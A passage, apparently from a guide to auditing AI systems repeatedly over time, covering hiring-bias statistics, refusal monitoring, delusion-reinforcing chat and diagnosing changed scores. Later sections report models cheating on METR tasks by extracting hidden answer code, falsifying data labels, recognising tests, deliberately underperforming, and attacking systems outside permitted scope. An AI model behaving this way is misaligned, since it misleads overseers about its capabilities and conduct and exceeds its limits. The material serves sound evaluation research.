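Companies may also fix only what auditors test. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which both had faced a public audit. A 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms tested a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A repeated audit therefore needs some tasks that the company hasn't seen in an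 earlier report, as well as the anchor items.

### Selection rates and matched pairs

Decisions about job applicants usually don't have a right answer, as each of those photographs did, so auditors compare how often applicants from each group succeed. Suppose the furniture shop starts using a language model to choose applicants for interview, and tests it on 100 applications from each of two groups. In the first round, the model selects 40% of group A and 36% of group B. After an update, it selects 44% of group A and 33% of group B.

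The ratio of the two rates has fallen from 0.90 to 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The update seems to have turned an acceptable system into a suspect one. But the gap has grown by only 7 points, from 4 to 11, and the standard error of that growth combines the noise in all four rates:

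√((0.40 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.64 + 0.44 × 0.56 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 100) = 9.7 points.

The 95% interval runs from −12 to +26 points, so the data are compatible with either a large deterioration or an improvement. If the model had selected three more people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.82 and passed. Even if the true rates had stayed at 40% and 36%, the ratio would fall below 0.80 in about a quarter of rounds this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point growth in the gap, each round would need about 1,500 applications per group.

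Matched pairs reduce the noise. The shop writes 100 applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a name typical of group A and the other a name typical of group B. It uses the same pairs in both rounds. The invented results below have the same selection rates as before.

| Which copies the model selects | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 34 | 30 |
| Only the copy with the group A name | 6 | 14 |
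| Only the copy with the group B name | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 58 | 53 |

Suppose 11 pairs moved one step in favour of group A between the rounds and 4 moved one step in favour of group B. The growth is again 7 points, but its standard error is now √(15 − 7²/100)/100, or 3.8 points. The interval, −0.5 to +14.5, only just includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a growth of this size, the shop would need about 230 pairs, or 460 applications per round instead of 3,000.

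The second round also supports a conclusion on its own. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two copies got different results. If b pairs favour A and c favour B, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The second round gives (11 − 1)²/17 = 5.9, and the first gives (4 − 1)²/8 = 1.1. It would be a mistake to infer from these two numbers that the update caused the discrimination, since the growth itself is not quite significant. The shop has good evidence that its model now prefers group A names, though, and it should stop that whether the preference is new or old.

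Comparing pairs of applications that differ only in the name shows whether the model responds to the name itself, but it misses other sources of unequal treatment. If an update makes the model stricter about gaps in employment, it affects both copies equally, while among real applicants it disadvantages mothers more than fathers. To detect this, the shop needs the selection rates of real applicants, even though those rates are noisy.

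### Hiring models from 2023 to 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used matched pairs on a much larger scale. They presented 14 models with 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job postings and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the white names by 2.12 percentage points (interval 1.82 to 2.43). Each of the 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a preference for the Black names, which reached 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

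The gap against Black applicants in OpenAI's models went from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 with GPT-4o-mini in 2024, then to −0.14 with GPT-5.4-mini in 2026, which is indistinguishable from zero. An employer who replaced each model with the next and tested only for bias against Black applicants would have recorded steady success and missed that the gap had reversed with GPT-4o-mini. The test for a gap should therefore be two-sided.

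A small net gap can also hide many decisions that depended on a name. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the two applicants got different answers in 1,396 pairs, and 953 of those favoured the white name. With Llama-3.1-8B, they got different answers in 3,643 pairs. The size of the net gap implies that about 1,460 of these favoured the white name, more than with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, even though Llama-3.1-8B favoured the other name overall. Auditors should report both counts.

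The study compares successive products, so it is weaker evidence of how a single system changes over time. Its only model from 2023 is GPT-3.5-turbo, so its general claim of a reversal "across generations" depends on that model alone. The researchers also switched off reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, and Kaplan's experiments suggest that reasoning can change such results considerably.

Changes that have nothing to do with race or sex can be unfair too. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), AI companies' "fast" and "slow" models rate the same job applications differently. For one job type, Gemini's fast model gave an average rating of 62.5 and its slow model 33.3, while ChatGPT's fast model gave 65.8 and its slow model 43.3. Some ratings also drifted significantly between repeated runs. If a provider routes requests to the fast model at busy times, an applicant's chances may depend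 on when the employer processes the application.

### Refusals and political slant

Refusals are easy to count. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a public system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Wikipedia's neutral tone gives a model little reason to refuse apart from the topic. In the summer of 2025, the models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the passages. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel in August, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers mention the war in Gaza and a new bill in Texas as possible reasons, but their only evidence is the timing.

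Dai and colleagues' 3,121 passages fall into 52 categories, with about 60 in each. At a refusal rate of 3%, a typical category contains two refusals, so three or four more can look like a new policy. Testing each category at the 5% level will also produce two or three false alarms per round. Dai and colleagues sensibly present their findings as leads for journalists and other researchers to follow up.

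A falling refusal rate isn't necessarily an improvement. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes models that refuse nothing but give heavily slanted answers, and these models would pass an audit that checks only for refusals. The paper also reports that AI judges detect political framing two to three times as often as people do, so people need to score some of the answers for slant.

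An AI system's answer may depend on who is asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which an invented user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost nobody else. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 did so only for conservative ones. Timoneda points out that the average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would have missed the change. The language of the question also matters. In a study he cites, Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

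Newer versions aren't reliably more even-handed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how similarly a model treats matching requests from opposite political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0%, and GPT-5.5 57.2%. Most of the fall came from differences in how helpful the answers were to each side, and much less from differences in tone. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 67.5%, and Grok 4.3 scored 48.4%.

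Null tests for political questions need to run for several days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots to rate presidential actions in the weeks before the American midterm elections. Ratings from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than ratings from two runs on the same day. These chatbots can search the web, so their answers may change with the news. To separate the model's effect from the news, testers can repeat part of the round with search switched off, if the provider allows it.

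### ChatGPT and delusions

Harm to mental integrity develops over a conversation, so testing a single answer reveals little about it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through the API and through the ordinary chat product. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing chatbot test. The messages include signs of mania, conspiracy theories and half-finished scientific ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 answers. For the chat product, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

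Two human graders and GPT-5 marked four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (disagreeing, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the human graders' average total per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

| System and interface | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour | Suggesting outside help |
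|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat product | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| ChatGPT-5, chat product | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat product. The difference in harmful behaviour is 5.3 points (standard error about 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. For ChatGPT-5 the difference is 0.3 points (standard error 0.8), which is no evidence of a difference. OpenAI offers both API endpoints specifically for studying the models in its chat product, but an auditor who relied on them would have exaggerated ChatGPT-4o's harm and therefore the improvement that ordinary users experienced with ChatGPT-5.

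The averages also don't show when in a conversation a model suggests outside help. In the chat product, the two models did this about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o did it mostly in the first few turns and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did it more as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern is clearly better for a user who is slipping into a delusion. A repeated test should therefore keep the scores for every turn.

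Kirgis and colleagues looked for change over time by comparing their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's mid-August results for the same 14 openings. GPT-5 graded both sets. In August, the ChatGPT-5 endpoint showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed, so the shift is less likely to be due to differences between the two teams' methods. The ChatGPT-5 endpoint's name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", is an alias, so OpenAI could replace the model behind it.

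With 14 conversations per condition, the study can detect only large differences. The two human graders also disagreed often. Their scores had a correlation of 0.41 across all behaviours and only 0.09 for harmful advice, so a change in the harmful advice score alone would be weak evidence that the system had changed. Each grader agreed with GPT-5 more than with the other grader. Clearer definitions and more training for the graders would improve the next round with little extra effort.

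### Harm that a test round misses

Some harms are too rare for a round of this size to detect. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. If the system seriously misleads one in 100,000 of them each week, it harms 8,000 people a week, but testers would need 300,000 realistic conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one case. Complaints and reports from doctors are better sources for finding these harms because they describe cases that have already happened, although testers cannot calculate a rate from them.

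Other harms build up slowly in the user. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides them into four groups: social and emotional effects such as loneliness, loss of skills through reliance on the system, shifts in beliefs, and mental illness. A message about feeling low may be harmless by itself but alarming if it is the tenth in a month. Tests of the model alone cannot measure such effects, so researchers have to study people, for example by asking participants to complete established questionnaires on loneliness or dependence several times.

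In the strongest design, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a system. Loneliness may rise in both groups because winter has begun, but the difference between the two increases is probably due to the system. Mitchell and colleagues describe trials of this type that lasted three to twelve weeks. However, participants drop out, know they are being watched, use the chatbot on the researchers' schedule, and may differ from people who would never volunteer. The provider may also update the model during a trial, so researchers need a fixed snapshot. By the time they publish, most users may have moved on to a newer model. Estimating loneliness from users' messages would be quicker, but Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak substitutes that depend heavily on context.

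Repeated testing also misses groups that nobody sampled. If all the shop's test messages come from fluent writers, the shop won't find out how the agent treats someone who dictates messages because of a disability, however many rounds it runs. Schwartz and colleagues recommend first using interviews and workshops to learn what worries the people closest to a system, then choosing behaviour that testers can observe for each worry. In their example, teachers fear that a classroom chatbot will replace their own judgement, so the evaluators look for teachers who stop reviewing material themselves. The shop could ask a disability organisation and its own complaints staff what worries them before it writes next year's questions.

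Finally, a test that ends with the decision doesn't measure whether a person can get a wrong decision corrected. For example, the 80-word limit from April might leave every decision unchanged but cut the sentence that tells customers how to complain. The shop can also have the simulated customer object to a wrong refusal, and count how often the agent corrects itself or passes the case to an employee.

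### Duties to assess again

An impact assessment brings this evidence together and records who might suffer harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, some organisations must carry one out before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and the procedure for complaints. The organisation must update the assessment if it considers that any of these has changed. Article 27 sets no fixed interval for updates, so an organisation that never tests the system may not learn that an update is needed.

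The furniture shop would fall under Article 27 if it used AI to decide who may pay in instalments. Gao, Jiang and Yan note that the Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, but as a private employer the shop would not have to assess its hiring model in this way. Article 72 separately requires the company that supplies the hiring model to collect and analyse data on the model's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check whether the model still complies with the law. Some of that data has to come from customers such as the shop.

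Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The duties on providers of the most capable models are separate from these rules.

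The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is independent of the EU, published a voluntary method called HUDERIA in 2024. Under HUDERIA, organisations analyse the context, consult affected people, assess risks and plan how to reduce them, and they repeat this work as the system or its surroundings change. They judge severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. These criteria are useful for setting the tolerance in a repeated test. The shop might accept an undetected change of 5 points in errors about delivery times, which it can put right with an apology, but not in wrongful accusations of fraud.

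New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, as in the shop's example. The law sets no minimum ratio between these rates, and auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An annual audit can also miss a reversal like the one at the ChatGPT-5 endpoint, which took two months.

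Few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had students check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The rate of compliance is unknown, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. The city's enforcement did little to clarify the rate. In December 2025, a New York State Comptroller audit reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

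## Finding the cause of a changed score and acting on it

Suppose the furniture shop's full run in May gives 74%, down from 84% in January, and a second run a few days later confirms the drop. The staff added the 80-word limit in April, but they don't know that the provider replaced the weights in March. The right response depends on the cause. If the word limit caused the drop, they can delete it at no cost. If the new weights caused it, going back to an older model may be expensive. If the scorer became stricter, the agent doesn't need to change.

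| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Run the old snapshot and the current model on the same day, with everything else equal | The old snapshot still gets its old score |
| New settings or instructions | Restore the recorded values one at a time | The old score returns with one of them |
| A better harness | Run the current model in the baseline's harness | The gain disappears |
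| Leaked items | Compare used items with sealed ones of equal difficulty | The gain appears only on the used items |
| A changed scorer | Mark the baseline's stored answers with today's scorer | The baseline's score changes too |
| Cheating | Read the logs of successful runs, close the loophole and rerun | Many of the successes disappear |
| Recognition of the test | Give the same tasks in a form taken from real use | The model behaves differently in the two forms |
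| Deliberate underperformance | Train copies of the old and new models briefly on correct answers | The new model's score jumps much more than the old one's |

Checking the scorer and the logs first makes sense because those checks need no new runs. Any of these causes can produce a large change. Changing the harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 36 points. Nineteen days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected the model's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

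Two causes can also act together. Suppose the shop tests all four combinations and gets 84% with the old weights and old instructions, 82% with only the weights changed, 80% with only the word limit added, and 74% with both. Separately, the changes lower the score by 2 and 4 points, but together they lower it by 10, perhaps because the new model omits the warranty's conditions to stay within the limit. Removing the limit would recover 8 points and restoring the weights would recover 6, so there is no single correct way to divide the drop between the two changes. The shop should remove the limit, which is free and recovers more. It would need several answers per question to measure effects this small, and it can test all four combinations only if the provider still offers the old snapshot.

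### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known argument about a changed score began in July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. They also gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically, and asked for only the code. The share of GPT-4's answers that LeetCode accepted without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that ChatGPT had become worse, and some headlines said it was getting stupider.

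Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in their newsletter. They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. Let g be the share of numbers that a model calls prime without really checking. On a test made up only of primes, its score is g. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites (numbers with smaller factors), its score is

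g/2 + (1 − g)/2 = 50%,

whatever g is. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composites, the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-4 had changed its guess, which looks like a collapse if every right answer is "yes". They also objected that the programming test had not checked whether the code itself was correct. The June version had put formatting marks around its programs, and the website rejected them for that reason.

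Chen and colleagues addressed both objections in a later version of the paper. With the formatting removed, GPT-4's success rate on the programming problems rose from 52% (26 problems) to 70% (35 problems). This improvement is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change, calculated without the paired results, runs from about −1 to +37 percentage points. On a set of 1,000 numbers that now included composites as well as primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

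This last result seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had called all the models equally bad at the task. The difference probably comes from the choice of composites. They had excluded those with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in that range. If the March version still classified 97.6% of the primes correctly, an overall accuracy of 84% means it also classified about 70% of the composites correctly. It could apparently detect easy factors even though it didn't carry out the full check.

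The June version mostly skipped the reasoning it had been told to do. The effect is clearer in a second task, where the models had to count "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

| GPT-4 | No request to reason | Request to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

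Chen and colleagues were right that the service had changed, and their null test supported this. On an opinion survey, two runs of the same GPT-3.5 snapshot disagreed on 2.8% or 7.0% of the answers, while the March and June snapshots disagreed on 27%. But the first version of their paper could not show a loss of capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. Neither side showed that the June snapshot could still do everything the March one could, which would have required a serious attempt to find the best prompt for each. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to draw out the same capability, but accepted that this is little comfort to someone whose software has stopped working. Zou, Chen's co-author, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether the models were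 getting better or worse in general.

### Three time horizons for one model

Scoring rules matter even more when a model cheats. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task ten times, solves it honestly twice, fails three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and 40% (two out of five) if the tester discards the five cheating attempts.

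METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in its simple harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
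| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard rule puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was several months older. Under the most generous rule, its horizon is more than 20 times as long. Someone following the trend could therefore report either no progress or an enormous jump, depending on the rule.

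The lowest figure reflects what the model achieves within the rules, given how often it cheats. The highest reflects how often it gets past the scorer, which is useful to someone who plans to rely on automatic checks. The middle figure comes closest to estimating the model's ability without cheating, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on the discarded attempts as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

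METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its competitors. It also believes that a prompt's wording affects how often a model cheats, so rewording the prompt could change the measured horizon without any change in capability.

The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the affected items again. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved check found 11 unintended solutions in a test of web research. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by almost four times as much. If a rerun is too expensive, testers can publish the numbers of honest successes, failures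 and cheating attempts, so readers can apply the same scoring rule to every round.

### When a model recognises the test

Testers measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, checking whether its internal activations differ between tests and ordinary use, or comparing its behaviour with and without signs of a test. These methods often give different results.

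*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of 37 open-weight models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best scored 71%, compared with 82% for people. Much of this came from recognizing the format. On prompts that separated exam-like wording from the actual purpose, the best model scored only 62%, and several others fell to about 50%.

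Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of them in the original wording and 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer. Compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real, so the greater caution was not limited to prompts that mentioned grading. A simple keyword rule missed nearly all of these effects, detecting one significant effect in 140 comparisons, compared with 21 when a language model judged the answers.

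Nayan and colleagues calculated 15 correlations between their measures, and only one was significant. Models that were better at spotting tests were also more easily swayed by how a request was framed. The other correlations were weak, so the researchers reject any single awareness score as a guide to safety in real use. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also argues against a single awareness rate and recommends reporting how models interpret the test, because different interpretations affect behaviour differently.

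Recent commercial models often mention being tested. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for that model than for earlier ones. Anthropic also writes, in its card for Claude Mythos 5, that awareness of being tested is "not always verbalized", so counting written remarks can miss much of it.

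Some apparent improvements are hard to interpret because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Astra may have behaved better because it recognised the test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

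OpenAI has some evidence that Astra's behaviour actually improved. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor raised 53% fewer flags at the second-highest level of severity for Astra than for Sol. Astra mentioned a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did so, the reduction was about 57%. Remarks about testing therefore don't explain the difference, although it could still come from models recognising tests without saying so.

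### Why a flat series can hide a rise

A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. If it could solve a share c of the tasks but intentionally fails a share u of those, its score is

S = c(1 − u).

Suppose a model could solve 40% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test in January and 60% in December. If it is honest in January but in December deliberately fails a third of the tasks it can solve, it scores 40% both times, even though it can solve 50% more tasks in December.

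If the model underperformed only on tasks it recognised as tests, and it recognised a share r of the tasks it could solve, its true capability c would be at most S/(1 − r), where S is its score. With a score of 40% and r = 20%, c could be no higher than 50%. But this limit is useless if the model recognises almost every task.

Underperformance is hard to detect because testers have to measure it against a capability they may not know, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore often build models with a known hidden ability and try to recover it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews this work. Some methods use further training to recover the ability, but tests based on internal readings work better on some models than others and often fail on other kinds of deception.

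Another method, taken from psychology, is to check whether a score is lower than guessing would produce. Clinicians use it to identify patients who exaggerate a memory problem. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of 17 or lower would happen by chance less than 4% of the time, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which doesn't push the score below chance if the right answers are spread evenly. The method would also miss a model that could score 80% but aims for 50%.

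These difficulties don't show that underperformance is common. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites research from 2024 in which some models underperformed without being told to, but much of the other evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research in a test that didn't prompt it to. Still, Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A flat score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore weaker evidence than a rise, because a model can fail on purpose but can only succeed at a task beyond its ability by cheating or luck.

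### Tests built from real use, and internal readings

One partial remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow this use, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
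3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Count the faults with a fixed scorer, then repeat the count on real conversations after release to check the forecast.

When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests.

Among faults whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's usual difficult prompts did so in 7. But over all 20 kinds of fault in GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21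 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system.

The furniture shop could replay last month's customer messages through a new model, with payments blocked. Like a shadow deployment, this tests only single answers. Few ordinary customers try to get the most out of the agent, so the shop still needs a best-effort run to measure capability.

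Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had only basic information, a judge comparing a simulated ending with the real one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. When the model could also consult the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool calls, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

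Testers with access to the weights can also train a probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes test prompts from real ones using the numbers the model computes as it processes them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a distinction in all six open models it examined. In Nayan and colleagues' study, probes still told the two apart almost perfectly after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. But a probe may have learned to recognise the format of exam questions, so its training examples should include test questions in casual language and real requests that look like exams.

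Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.6 and suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. The ordinary tests may therefore have been too favourable. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests, the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. The shop can't try any of this on a model it reaches through an API, but it can run its agent with reasoning both on and off, since Kaplan found that reasoning can hide most of a drift.

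### Deciding what to do

Testers should set the thresholds for action before they see the results. In a post published before Astra's release, OpenAI says that a model reaches its Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Words such as "many" leave room for argument, and a shop can usually be more exact. It might decide, for example, that an employee will approve every refund if errors on refund questions rise by more than 5 points.

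A threshold also has to balance false alarms against missed changes. Suppose one round in ten follows a harmful change, and the shop's test detects a change of that size 80% of the time at the usual 5% level. A false alarm costs €1,000 because an employee has to approve every refund for a week. Missing a change costs €10,000 more than catching it, because wrong refunds continue until the next round. The table shows the expected results of 100 rounds, with costs to the nearest €500.

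| Significance level for an alarm | False alarms | Missed changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 4.1 | €42,000 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.0 | €24,500 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 1.2 | €21,500 |
| 20% | 18.0 | 0.6 | €24,500 |

The 10% level is the cheapest here. If the shop could respond only by taking the agent offline, at a cost of €10,000, the 1% level would be the cheapest of the four. In general, acting is worthwhile if the probability that the change is real exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the extra cost of a missed change. In the first example, that is 1,000/11,000, or 9%.

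At the 5% level, the shop can expect 8 real alarms and 4.5 false ones, so an alarm is real 64% of the time. A second alarm from an independent repeat raises this to 97%. If the repeat raises no alarm, the probability that the first one was real is still 27%, well above 9%. The shop should therefore start approving refunds by hand after the first alarm. Even if one repeat is clean, it should continue until a larger test gives a clearer answer. It can wait for confirmation before doing anything expensive.

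The mildest response is often to clarify the instructions. When AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model attacked systems outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. After AISI stated the ban on internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Even two attacks on real systems would be serious, so an agent with dangerous abilities also needs limits that it cannot change. The shop can lower the refund limit or disconnect the payment tool in minutes. OpenAI gave Astra to a small group inside the company before making it more widely available, and paused work that did not meet its new safeguards.

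If new weights caused the change, the natural response is to return to an earlier version, provided it is still available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. The old model may also have security problems that the new one fixed, and restoring it doesn't delete notes that the agent stored in the meantime. After switching back, the shop should rerun the failed questions to check whether the old behaviour has returned.

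The people affected need to know what happened. Customers whose valid claims the agent rejected should get a correction, and the provider needs the failed questions and the dates. A useful notice gives the versions, the tasks affected, the size of the change and its uncertainty, and what users should do. During the dispute over GPT-4, Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story, since nobody can build dependable software on a system that changes without documentation. Providers that have signed the EU's code may also have to update their Model Report. If the risk is serious, they shouldn't wait for a complete explanation, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

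### Models with published weights

Most of these responses are impossible once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can download the weights and run them on a private computer. Those copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original files, and the developer cannot count, update or switch them off. Users can also remove any filters that came with the model and train it to refuse less.

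Those copies can still become more capable. A better harness published two years later also works with the old weights, so a later round may find that a model considered safe at release has crossed a threshold. The developer can then warn people and publish a safer successor, and hosting companies can stop offering the old model, but nobody can withdraw it from those who already have it. The developer therefore needs a best-effort run before publishing the weights, including fine-tuning and the strongest available harness, and a wide safety margin for methods that don't exist yet.

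Permanence is an advantage for someone who only wants to use such a model. If the shop downloaded one and ran it itself, it would always have the old version for comparison.

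## Paying for repeated tests and getting access

Repeating a test multiplies its cost, and a later round is only possible if the provider still offers the necessary access. For the furniture shop, most of the money goes on staff time. Organisations that test the most capable models on long tasks can also spend a lot on running the model, and they often depend on the goodwill of the company whose model they are testing.

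### A budget for one year

The yearly cost of a series of rounds is

C = R × (n × K × a + H),

where R is the number of rounds, n the number of items, K the number of attempts per item, a the price of one attempt, and H the cost of human work per round. That work includes reading answers, repairing the test and analysing the results.

Suppose the shop runs four full rounds a year and asks every question three times. The figures below are invented and based on 5 cents per answer and €40 per hour of staff time.

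| | 200 questions | 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the agent | €30 | €120 |
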